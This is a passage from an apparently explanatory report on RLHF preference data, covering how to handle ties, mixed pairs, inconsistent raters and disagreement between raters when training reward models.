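| Each is better in some way | Keep the good and bad ratings of both answers, and don't train on the pair as a tie | Attitude research on pictures, foods and objects |
| The rater can't judge | Send the pair to an expert, or drop it | Surveys with follow-up and "don't know" questions |
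| The rater's answer changes when repeated | Drop or downweight judgements of that kind | Preference data show the instability, but it is unclear whether filtering improves reward models |
| Raters differ but each is consistent | Keep every vote and model the spread | AI training experiments, with modest success at detecting disagreement |

When raters judge two responses equal, the developer can train on the tie with the Rao–Kupper loss or a soft label of 0.5. The 2024 experiments did not include a follow-up question to check ties, so ties that raters confirm might well be better training data than the ties in those experiments.

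Mixed pairs, in which each answer is better in a different way, should stay out of the tie data, because a tie would teach the reward model that, for example, a kind tone is worth as much as sound advice. The developer can train a second model on the ratings of bad points and use it to flag answers that have a serious fault despite a high overall score. If the raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can also use the mixed pairs to find trade-offs that they need to decide and write into the guidelines.

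With 50 raters, each would see only ten repeated pairs, too few to judge them individually. Someone who gives the same answer 70% of the time would match on five or fewer of the ten about 15% of the time, and on nine or ten just as often, so the developer would end up dismissing people for bad luck. The repeats work better for comparing topics or types of question. A simple weight for each is 2a − 1, where a is the share of repeated pairs on which raters chose the same side both times, leaving out pairs they called a tie either time. The weight is 0 at 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and 0.36 at 68%. This rule is an illustration that nobody seems to have tried on a reward model, and it would unfairly discount topics on which people waver because both answers have merit. Leaving the mixed pairs out of the calculation reduces this problem.

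The repeated pairs also help to interpret disagreement between raters. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes raters who hold different views of the right label from raters who express the same view inconsistently. If raters match their own earlier choices 80% of the time and each other 78% of the time, nearly all the disagreement is inconsistency, and a distributional reward model would be learning noise. If they match themselves 80% of the time but each other only 55%, they hold different views and the spread is worth modelling. This comparison requires giving the same 500 pairs to one rater twice and to several others.

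A factual question should get a single label rather than a spread of ratings, even when raters disagree consistently. For a question about the safety of ibuprofen, the label should be a pharmacist's answer, no matter how many lay raters choose the other reply.
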